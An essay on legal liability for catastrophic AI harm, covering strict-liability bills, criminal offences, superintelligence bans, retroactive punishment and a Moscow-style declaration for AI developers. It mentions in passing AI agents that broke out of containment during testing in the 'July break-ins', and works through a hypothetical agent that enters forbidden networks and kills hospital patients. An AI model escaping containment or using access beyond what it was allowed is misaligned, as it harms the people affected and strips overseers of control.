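The Future of Life Institute wants state legislatures to declare the development of frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models, an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make a developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would take effect 90 days after a state enacted it, though the draft leaves both the computing threshold and the 90-day period open to change.

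If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, even if another was bankrupt. That developer could then claim shares from the others. Universities, cloud providers, users and operators not under the developer's control would be exempt from the new liability but would remain liable under other law. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers pay instead.

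The bill adds up all deaths caused by one developer's models over twelve months, so the hundred deaths need not occur in a single disaster. If ChatGPT caused a hundred suicides in a year, OpenAI could be strictly liable for all of them, although each family would have to prove that the chatbot had caused the death. A company with hundreds of millions of users seems more likely to become liable this way than through a bioweapon.

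The bill would not have covered the July break-ins, because the known damage was far below its thresholds. A developer whose agents caused $900 million of damage would face only ordinary law. Above the thresholds, a developer could still be judgment-proof, since the bill requires neither insurance nor minimum assets. The penalty of $5 million per violation adds almost nothing to a billion-dollar claim. Several provisions also refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never properly defines.

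### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe adapts the British failure-to-prevent offences to AI. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. They would not have to prove intent by the AI or anyone at the company. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions against such harm.

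His definition of deployment includes using a system internally, so an escape during testing would qualify. But he requires a defendant to have both developed and deployed the system. Read literally, this excludes an operator that uses another company's model dangerously.

Unlike an award of damages, a conviction could let a court order the company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation while it builds a proper safety programme. Slabe does not specify fines or prison terms. As a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that exposed company officers to up to 25 years in prison, so he evidently thinks severe penalties are politically possible.

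Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Slabe discusses, proposes a simpler alternative. He would treat an AI system that a company controls and benefits from like an employee, so that its acts would count as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its precautions were. Courts would also have to infer a state of mind from patterns in the AI's behaviour, which would require a long and expensive investigation. Slabe's own version avoids both problems, but it would give companies the familiar incentive to produce paperwork that looks reasonable. He expects few convictions and hopes that the threat of a public trial over a company's safeguards will change how the industry works.

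Since a new offence could not apply to acts already committed, it would not reach the July break-ins.

### Prison for building superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's bill would punish developers before any harm occurs. It would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow a government, or has dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, MeriTalk reports. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The maximum sentence would be 20 years, which Sanders' office compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

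A ban of this kind avoids two weaknesses of damages. It applies while the company still exists and the courts still work, and, like the Park doctrine, it reaches executives personally. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they may not know in advance whether they are about to commit the offence. People who make nuclear weapons, by contrast, nearly always know what they are making. A legislature could punish only developers who knew what they were building, but that would give them a reason not to find out.

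The summary also threatens companies with the "corporate death penalty". According to Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, the term usually means dissolving a company or revoking its right to operate, but Sanders's office did not explain how it would work. If dissolution follows any violation, a company that has already committed one loses nothing more by continuing and has a strong reason to conceal what it has built. The same lack of marginal deterrence weakened the Moscow Declaration. To avoid it, the bill would need a lighter penalty for developers who stop and report themselves.

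When Sanders announced the bill, its full text was not yet public and its support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but a new version would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

The British bill came shortly before. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of human extinction, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that it would restrict AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round human authorities. It would also create criminal offences, curb work that leads towards such systems and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual members very rarely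 become law without government support.

Neither bill therefore gives a developer much reason to fear prison now. The bills may still have some effect as signs of future law, since a company planning a five-year project has to consider what a future legislature might do.

### The Illinois promise of protection

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. It also relies on advance announcement, but of an exemption from liability. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its tests.

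Even these duties had exceptions. A developer did not need to publish anything new if it could not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It covered harm done through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal for a person. These thresholds are close to the Future of Life Institute's, but crossing them has the opposite consequence. A merely careless developer that met the bill's conditions could have to pay $900 million for $900 million of property damage, but nothing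 for $1.1 billion. The Price-Anderson Act also limits what nuclear companies pay, but it guarantees victims a large sum first.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and warned of inconsistent rules in different states, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Under the bill, a company would have given up little to receive near-total protection, although publishing protocols has some value because outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did.

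Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic preferred another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that the usual rule for highly dangerous activities does not depend on the defendant's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved.

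Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported in May that OpenAI had since disavowed the liability shield and backed a different bill, SB 315. SB 3444 missed several committee deadlines, and the senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and it requires large developers to report risks from their models (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It also requires annual independent audits of their safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The research on corporate crime suggests that regular outside inspection may change conduct more than a threat of damages alone.

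### The case for strict liability

In negligence cases, courts usually consider how carefully someone did something, not whether they should have done it at all. If someone runs over a pedestrian in a large car, Weil explains, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court might check that an AI developer ran the standard tests without asking whether it should have released the model. Since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, a developer could follow every accepted practice and still create a serious danger.

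Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm that danger causes. The company knows more about its models than any judge or regulator, and it would save money by taking any precaution, including delay, that cost less than the harm it prevented. The law professor Porcaro (2026) adds in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that judges and juries would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what a reasonable company would have done.

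The other main argument concerns evidence. The Future of Life Institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that victims cannot prove carelessness when the company holds the records of how it designed and tested its model. Negligence law can also discourage a company from looking for problems, because a worrying test result shows that it knew of the danger. A strictly liable company would have to pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has much less to lose by running the test.

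OpenAI's admissions about July weaken this argument a little, because the company published evidence against itself. But it did so voluntarily, and companies do not always welcome outside scrutiny. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them said they had been the company's contact with two outside groups reviewing the July events. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

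Courts can sometimes infer fault without seeing a company's records. Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably conclude from that alone that someone was at fault. This inference works when everybody knows what a safe system would have done, but it helps less when a chatbot has given subtly bad advice over several months.

Governments can also make evidence easier to obtain while still requiring fault. The EU lets courts order disclosure and presume a defect, and Slabe would make the company prove its precautions. These methods address much of the argument about hidden evidence, but not Weil's point that reasonable care may be inadequate.

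### Lost benefits, open models and many hands

Slabe has some sympathy for strict liability in civil cases but rejects it for the criminal offence he proposes. He argues that transporting nuclear waste serves a single purpose, so society loses little if the law discourages some of it, whereas AI has a very wide range of beneficial uses. He also thinks that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a criminal conviction is meant to express.

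In response to the worry about lost benefits, Weil argues that a developer will still release a model whose benefits clearly exceed its risks, because customers will pay more for it, and that liability would hold back only models whose expected harm was close to their benefits. This is right if the developer collects most of the benefits, but often it will not. Suppose a model would bring society $1 billion of benefits and $300 million of expected harm, while its developer would earn $200 million. Society would gain $700 million from its release, but a strictly liable developer would lose $100 million and so withhold it. Vaccine manufacturers left the American market in the 1980s for much the same reason. Weil accepts that companies underinvest in safety research because others share the benefit, and he suggests prizes and subsidies.

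Another objection is Shavell's finding that a company unable to pay for all the harm it causes may take more care under negligence than under strict liability. This applies to the largest AI disasters. But negligence has this advantage only if courts can identify the right precaution, and for new AI models they often cannot.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder still. A business may build an agent on an open model, run it on another firm's servers and harm a third company. The Future of Life Institute would make the original developer liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe in the five years after release, including one caused by a modified version. Without such a rule, a developer could reduce its liability by giving the model away. But the rule would also make the developer bear the risk of a product it can't monitor or recall, so it might stop releasing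 open models. Developers abroad could keep releasing them, and Weil warns that judgments against those developers are hard to enforce if they have few assets in the victim's country.

Some contributions to harm are too indirect for any court to impose liability. Weil gives the example of Meta's 2024 release of Llama 3.1, an open model. If the release helped rivals catch up, leading developers may have rushed out their own models carelessly. Nobody harmed by one of those models could plausibly have sued Meta.

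Supporters of strict liability disagree about how to divide responsibility among the developer, host, operator and user. The Future of Life Institute would place all of the new liability on developers. Porcaro suggests that the hosting company and the user might be jointly liable. Lior thinks that developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contributed to the harm. Although it produces the most complicated lawsuits, Lior's approach seems the most sensible, because an operator that removes a safeguard should not escape liability while the company that installed it pays.

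### What courts would probably do now

Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely, under present law, to impose strict liability on a technology they find useful. If he is right, plaintiffs will have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Axios points out that this is harder while the industry's norms are still forming.

The existing rules support him. Courts apply strict liability to activities that are dangerous even when done carefully and that are uncommon. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, although very few companies train frontier models. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage, while the July agents mainly obtained data. He thinks judges could still extend the rule, particularly if a cyberattack caused physical harm.

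A legislature is therefore more likely than a court to introduce strict liability, and it could tell developers in advance when the rule would take effect. If a judge extended the rule instead, the first company to lose would have to pay under a standard that nobody had clearly announced.

The July break-ins were in some ways the easiest case for strict liability. Each company was testing its own model, so no operator or customer shared the blame. The public would lose little if the companies tested more cautiously, and they could easily pay for the damage. Yet most of the legislative effort has focused on disasters with a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage, where the objections to strict liability are strongest and even a rich company might be unable to pay.

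## What a Moscow-style declaration for AI would have to say

Some campaigners already threaten AI developers with trials. Holly Elmore, in *Holly's basilisk* (2026), imagines a "warning shot", an AI disaster that alarms the public but that humanity survives. She expects the public to demand an end to AI development and then to turn on the people who had continued it. She suggests they might face "Berkeley trials" and thinks they would probably go to jail.

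Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause development of the most advanced AI. Her title plays on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that tortures people who did not help build it. She thinks people in the AI industry fear missing out on a superintelligent future and never ask how others would judge them if the world stopped AI development in time.

In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026), her interviewer, Shapira, asked whether she would really imprison people for work they had done before a ban. She said it would be just, but she wanted an international court and no vigilante justice. She added that prosecutors might give up prison sentences in exchange for help in making AI safe. Her main aim was to persuade employees to leave now. Shapira, who supports her organisation, disagreed about punishing past work. He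 thought campaigners should get a law passed and that people who broke it afterwards should be punished.

Her warning has the same weakness as a deterrent that the Moscow Declaration had for an ordinary guard. Suppose an engineer sees a 10% chance of a survivable disaster, a 20% chance that governments would then set up a tribunal, and a 10% chance that the tribunal would charge people at his level. He would put his risk of trial at 0.2%. An engineer who thinks his work is safe would put it lower.

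A 2026 post on an internet forum described a more drastic idea. After a catastrophe, legislators would declare that a particular company had lost its limited liability, the rule that a company's owners normally lose no more than they invested. Victims could then take everything its executives owned, and perhaps pursue its employees, shareholders and lawyers. The writer did not want anyone to pass such a law, and feared that the public would use it against ordinary companies, but hoped that executives would behave better if they could imagine it happening. One reader replied that it would be a bill of attainder, meaning punishment by a legislature without a trial.

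### Punishing what was lawful at the time

Elmore expects defendants to argue that building superintelligence was not a crime when they did it. She answers that the Nuremberg defendants made much the same argument and it did not save them. But training a large AI model is legal, so her proposed charge resembles the Nuremberg charge of starting a war, against which that argument was strongest.

The law on retroactive criminal punishment has also become stricter since 1946. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids it, and governments cannot suspend that rule even in wartime. The Convention's drafters added a paragraph about acts that were criminal under the general principles of "civilised nations". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), they did so to remove any doubt about the trials after the Second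 World War, not to create a general exception.

Two of the court's cases show where the limit lies. Lithuania convicted a man of genocide for killings in 1953, under a 2003 law that extended genocide to the destruction of political groups. The court ruled against Lithuania because international law in 1953 did not define genocide so broadly. But it accepted Latvia's conviction of a man for war crimes in the Second World War, because the laws of war already prohibited what he had done. The court still applies the rule, and in May 2026 it found that Türkiye had broken it by convicting a man of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation (European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgement concerning Türkiye* (2026)).

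The American Constitution also bans retroactive criminal laws. Congress may not retroactively make an act a crime, increase its punishment, or relax the rules of evidence to make a conviction easier. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation* (2026) explains that Congress cannot avoid the ban by calling an essentially criminal penalty "civil". The Constitution would not bind an international tribunal, but the treaty that established the International Criminal Court contains its own ban.

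Prosecutors could still bring charges under existing law, most obviously for reckless homicide, which means killing someone by knowingly ignoring a serious risk. But the precedents in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* are discouraging. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, and the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but found no basis for charging the company or its engineers.

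Marjorie Knoller's two dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco after about thirty incidents in which they threatened people or other dogs, or got out of control. Professionals had told her to muzzle and train them. A jury convicted her of murder, and California's Supreme Court later held that the charge required only that she knew she was endangering someone's life.

Elmore says that AI companies have been "writing their own prosecution" by describing the dangers of advanced AI while continuing to build it. Knoller's case suggests Elmore is partly right. But Knoller knew which animals were dangerous and what they were likely to do. A chief executive's remark that AI could end civilisation is much vaguer than thirty incident reports about one model. The companies' own records of tests that went wrong would be better evidence.

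### Making companies pay afterwards

Congress has "much greater leeway" to impose civil liability retroactively, according to the Congressional Research Service. Courts strike down such a law only if it is irrational or particularly harsh, and they have upheld retroactive civil penalties larger than the actual damage. They seldom object to a law that reaches back a year or two, and one appeals court accepted seven years. But in 1998 the Supreme Court rejected a law that made a company pay millions of dollars to support retired miners 27 years after it had stopped mining coal. Congress must also state clearly that a law applies to the past, and it cannot reopen cases that the courts have finally decided.

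So Congress could probably pass a law in 2029 that made developers pay for harm from models they had released in 2027. A declaration in 2027 would strengthen that law, because companies usually complain that they could not have foreseen retroactive liability, and they could hardly say so if their own government had announced it. An advance warning is therefore more useful in a civil case than in a criminal one.

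The attainder objection to the forum proposal is strong, though it would not be strong against every law that singles out a company. Attainder claims rarely succeed. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills of Attainder* counted only five successes in the Supreme Court since 1789. TikTok challenged a law that named it and barred it from the American market unless its Chinese owner sold it. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected the attainder claim because the law had the "forward-looking" purpose of preventing a threat to national security, and because TikTok could return whenever its owner sold it. The court assumed, without deciding, that the ban on attainders protects companies.

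Congress could therefore probably order a named AI developer to stop a dangerous kind of work. The forum proposal would take individuals' property because of what their company had already done, and confiscation is one of the punishments the ban was meant to prevent. A general law that removed limited liability from a future date would not have this problem. Shareholders in American national banks lived under such a rule until the 1930s. If their bank failed, they could lose their investment and then owe as much again.

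### Who is warned, and for what

The *Moscow Declaration on Atrocities* (Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin, 1943) begins by citing evidence of atrocities received "from many quarters". Governments that wanted to warn AI developers today could cite the break-ins of July 2026, but they might have to admit some failures of their own. LawAI (2026), an American research institute, lists the British government's AI Security Institute among the bodies that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. A declaration that exempted government laboratories would invite the same charge of hypocrisy that Germans could make about Katyn, where Soviet forces had massacred Polish prisoners.

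The three leaders claimed to speak for 32 allied nations. The signatures of the United States and China would matter most on an AI declaration, because most of the leading developers are there.

The 1943 warning covered everyone who had taken "a consenting part" in atrocities. Applied to AI, those words could cover a receptionist at OpenAI. They could also encourage the solidarity that Hans Frank demanded of his colleagues in Poland, since employees who all face the same charge have little reason to inform on one another. A better declaration would give each group a separate duty. The company would pay for the harm. Its officers would answer personally if they knew of a particular danger and had the power to stop it. An engineer would risk punishment only if he falsified a test or hid its result, and an operator only if it removed a safeguard or used the system carelessly.

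*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) discusses the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding one responsible person when programmers, executives and users all contributed to an outcome. International law can already punish a superior who fails to prevent a subordinate's crimes. But an AI agent is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, so governments would have to write a new rule for officers.

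Engineers face less legal risk under present law. According to Just Security, American prosecutors won convictions against managers of Backpage, a website whose staff edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx, which had carried parcels for illegal pharmacies on the same terms as for any other customer. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model is more like FedEx than like Backpage's managers.

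In 1943 the leaders named particular crimes, such as the shooting of hostages and of Cretan peasants, so their meaning was clear. American officials have come closest to this for AI in an August 2025 letter about sexualised chatbot conversations with children. In it, 44 attorneys general told the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (404 Media (2025)). They also promised to act faster than officials had over social media, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI*. The victims and the conduct are clear, but the word "knowingly" gives a company a reason not to look too closely at what its chatbot says. A broader declaration could name deaths, serious injuries, and the failure of hospitals, power grids or water supplies, and could apply whether or not the company had checked what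 its AI was doing.

### Courts, records and a way out

In 1943 the leaders promised to send each suspect "back to the scene" of his crimes. An AI system can kill people in a country where its developer has no staff or property. A local court could order the developer to pay, but courts in the developer's home country would have to enforce the order. Countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both, and China does not extradite its own citizens. The signatories would therefore need to pass matching laws before the declaration could have much effect.

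The Allies left the major criminals, whose offences had "no particular geographical location", to a later joint decision. They could wait because they were going to occupy Germany. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in thirty countries, a joint decision would give the developer's home government a veto over the prosecution of one of its most valuable companies. The signatories should choose the court beforehand, while none of them knows whose company will be prosecuted.

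A declaration would hardly need lists of suspects if each company had to name the officer responsible for a model before releasing it. The useful records show what the company's tests found, who saw the results, who approved the release, and what the agent then did. Companies hold nearly all of these records, so a declaration could require developers to deposit copies with someone independent, and let judges assume the worst if records were missing, as the EU's new product liability law does.

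The 1943 text warned people who had not taken part in atrocities not to start, but offered nothing to those who had taken part and then stopped. Elmore's essay has the same gap, though in speaking to Shapira she suggested leniency for those who cooperate. A commenter on her post went further, and would leave company leaders alone if they paused soon but send them to an international tribunal if they continued until a catastrophe. An official declaration could promise not to prosecute people who report a danger and stop it in time, while still making their company pay for any harm. It should also protect employees who report their own managers.

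### A sample clause

Put together, these choices might produce something like this:

> From 1 January 2029, a developer will pay for any death, serious injury or failure of essential services that its AI system causes, however careful the developer was. An operator will pay if it was careless. An officer who knows that a system is likely to cause such harm, and can stop it but does not, will stand trial. The courts of the country where the harm occurs will hear the case. If the harm occurs in more than three countries, a joint tribunal, which we will set up before 2029, will hear the case. Before releasing a system, or testing it with access to the internet, a developer will name the officer responsible and deposit its test records with the tribunal. We will not prosecute anyone for a danger that he reports and stops in time. We will pass the necessary laws before 2029, hand over suspects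 and enforce one another's judgments.

Suppose a Californian company releases an AI agent in March 2029. A small Canadian firm uses the agent to maintain customers' computers and removes a limit on which networks it may enter. The agent gets into the systems of a hospital in Poland and disables the monitors in intensive care. Four patients die. The hospital and the families lose €60 million, and the Canadian firm has €2 million in assets.

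A Polish court would hear the case. The families would have to prove that the agent caused the deaths, but not that the developer was careless. The Canadian firm was careless and would pay its €2 million, and the developer would pay the other €58 million. If Canada had not signed, the families might find it hard to collect from the Canadian firm, but the developer would have to pay whatever the firm did not. The civil part of the clause works reasonably well here.

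The criminal part works less well. Suppose the deposited records show that the agent entered a forbidden network in one of 200 tests, and that the responsible officer saw this result and approved the release. She knew of a risk, but a prosecutor could hardly prove she knew that harm was "likely", so she would probably go free. If the governments replaced "is likely to" with "could", they would threaten almost everyone who has ever approved an advanced AI model. They might do better to require her to stop after any unexplained break-in. The prosecutor would then need to prove only that she had seen the result and carried on.

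The clause would also apply to a model released in 2027 if it caused harm after the starting date. Companies would therefore have a reason to withdraw dangerous old models before that date. Developers of open models could not withdraw theirs, because other people already have copies.

### How AI developers differ from the men warned in 1943

The officer in the example took a risk but, unlike the men at Majdanek, did not mean to kill. Coco notes that international courts have generally demanded a high degree of intent or knowledge. On one view, a person need only have known that the harm would follow "in the ordinary course of events". *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts, whose median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused event on the scale of extinction was 5%. Someone who accepts that estimate does not know that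 the disaster will happen, so taking the risk, however appalling, would not make them a murderer under existing international law.

People who take risks with AI may also do some good. A model that might help a terrorist might also help find a new medicine, whereas the executions condemned in the Moscow warning had no comparable benefit. This is a good reason to reserve prison for people who ignore or hide a specific danger, and to rely on financial liability in other cases.

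Another difference is that Roosevelt did not need German votes, taxes or campaign donations. AI companies lobby the governments that would threaten them, and those governments want the growth and weapons that AI may bring. The Americans released the German war criminals they held early once they needed West German soldiers, and a government could be just as lenient with a company whose models its army depends on. Allowing victims to sue without official permission would help, because a government would then have to change the law to rescue the company. The modern threat is much more credible in one respect, though, because the United States can already arrest the head of an American AI company.

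Developers also say that if they stopped, less careful rivals would take their place. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who held back on humanoid robots before deciding that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Elmore calls this argument the "Anthropic Defense" and compares it to the plea of following orders. The Nuremberg Charter let judges reduce a sentence because of superior orders, but did not allow such orders as a defence. A court could treat competition the same way.

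She is right that competition should not excuse reckless conduct, but rejecting that excuse does not solve the problem of deterrence. A manager who believes a worse company would take over may think that stopping would save nobody. The best answer is to threaten every leading developer at once, so that a company that slows down does not lose the market to one that faces no penalty. A declaration that left out China or the United States would be much weaker for this reason too.

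The last difference is the size of the possible harm. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A company that caused a second pandemic could not pay for the damage, and there would be no trial if the disaster destroyed the courts or killed everyone.

### Making rivals share the bill

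Compulsory insurance would cover only a small part of a catastrophe. Friedman, who wrote as a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that the other leading AI companies should pay whatever the responsible company cannot, which he calls shared residual liability. American states already use a similar arrangement for insurance, in which surviving insurers cover the claims of a failed competitor's customers. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as the computing power it uses and its revenue from AI.

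In the earlier example, a company with $50 billion refused to spend $100 million on removing a 0.1% chance of $500 billion of harm. Under Friedman's scheme, its rivals would owe the $450 billion that it could not pay. If they could afford it, their expected liability would be:

0.001 × $450 billion = $450 million

A single rival with a 40% share would expect to lose $180 million, so it would do better to pay for the whole $100 million precaution than to do nothing. The careless company still has no financial reason of its own to act, so the scheme works only if its rivals can see what it is doing and can bargain with it or pressure it.

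Friedman expects them to do this through safety agreements, outside audits and shared tools for controlling AI. They might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and give better terms to members that meet higher standards. Competition law might hinder such agreements, so he would add an explicit exemption. The exemption carries a risk, because companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices or how to keep out newcomers.

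One objection is that a company will take more risks if others pay for its mistakes. Friedman answers that this already happens, except that the victims now bear the losses. He would normally make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay, so it would have no less to lose than it does today. But he would allow exceptions, for example to save a company close to a safety breakthrough. It would be odd for the company that caused the disaster to survive on its competitors' money, and he suggests it might have to repay them over time.

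A terrible AI accident would probably wreck every AI company's share price on the same day, just when the surviving companies had to find $450 billion. Insurers' guarantee funds mostly avoid this problem. Foreign developers outside the scheme would pay nothing. As Friedman concedes, the scheme also depends on courts finding the first company liable, which they may seldom do under present law.

### Personal penalties and penalties for risk

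Executives cannot pay for a catastrophe either, but they can go to prison, and a rule could make them return several years' pay after a disaster. The rule would have little effect unless it also barred the company from paying the penalty for them and banned insurance against it.

Threats against individuals may work better on AI staff than they did on German soldiers. A soldier who refused to take part in a massacre could fear a transfer to the front, while an AI engineer can resign, give up some shares and find another well-paid job. This makes Elmore's appeal to employees more realistic than her forecast of trials. But the most worried employees would leave first, and the company would carry on with the least worried.

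None of these penalties can influence a company that expects a disaster to leave no functioning court. Governments would have to punish the dangerous act itself, before anyone was hurt. They could fine a company for testing an agent without adequate barriers, or for ignoring an alarm, and order it to stop until it had fixed the problem. In the Polish example, an inspector who read the deposited records in January could have halted the release two months before the four patients died. American courts have allowed preventive laws, as in TikTok's case, which suggests that such orders could survive a legal challenge.

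Penalties for risk require inspectors who understand the technology. These penalties will sometimes stop a project that would have done no harm, and companies will complain, occasionally with good reason. But the threat is much easier to believe than that of a future Nuremberg, because the penalty could come within weeks.
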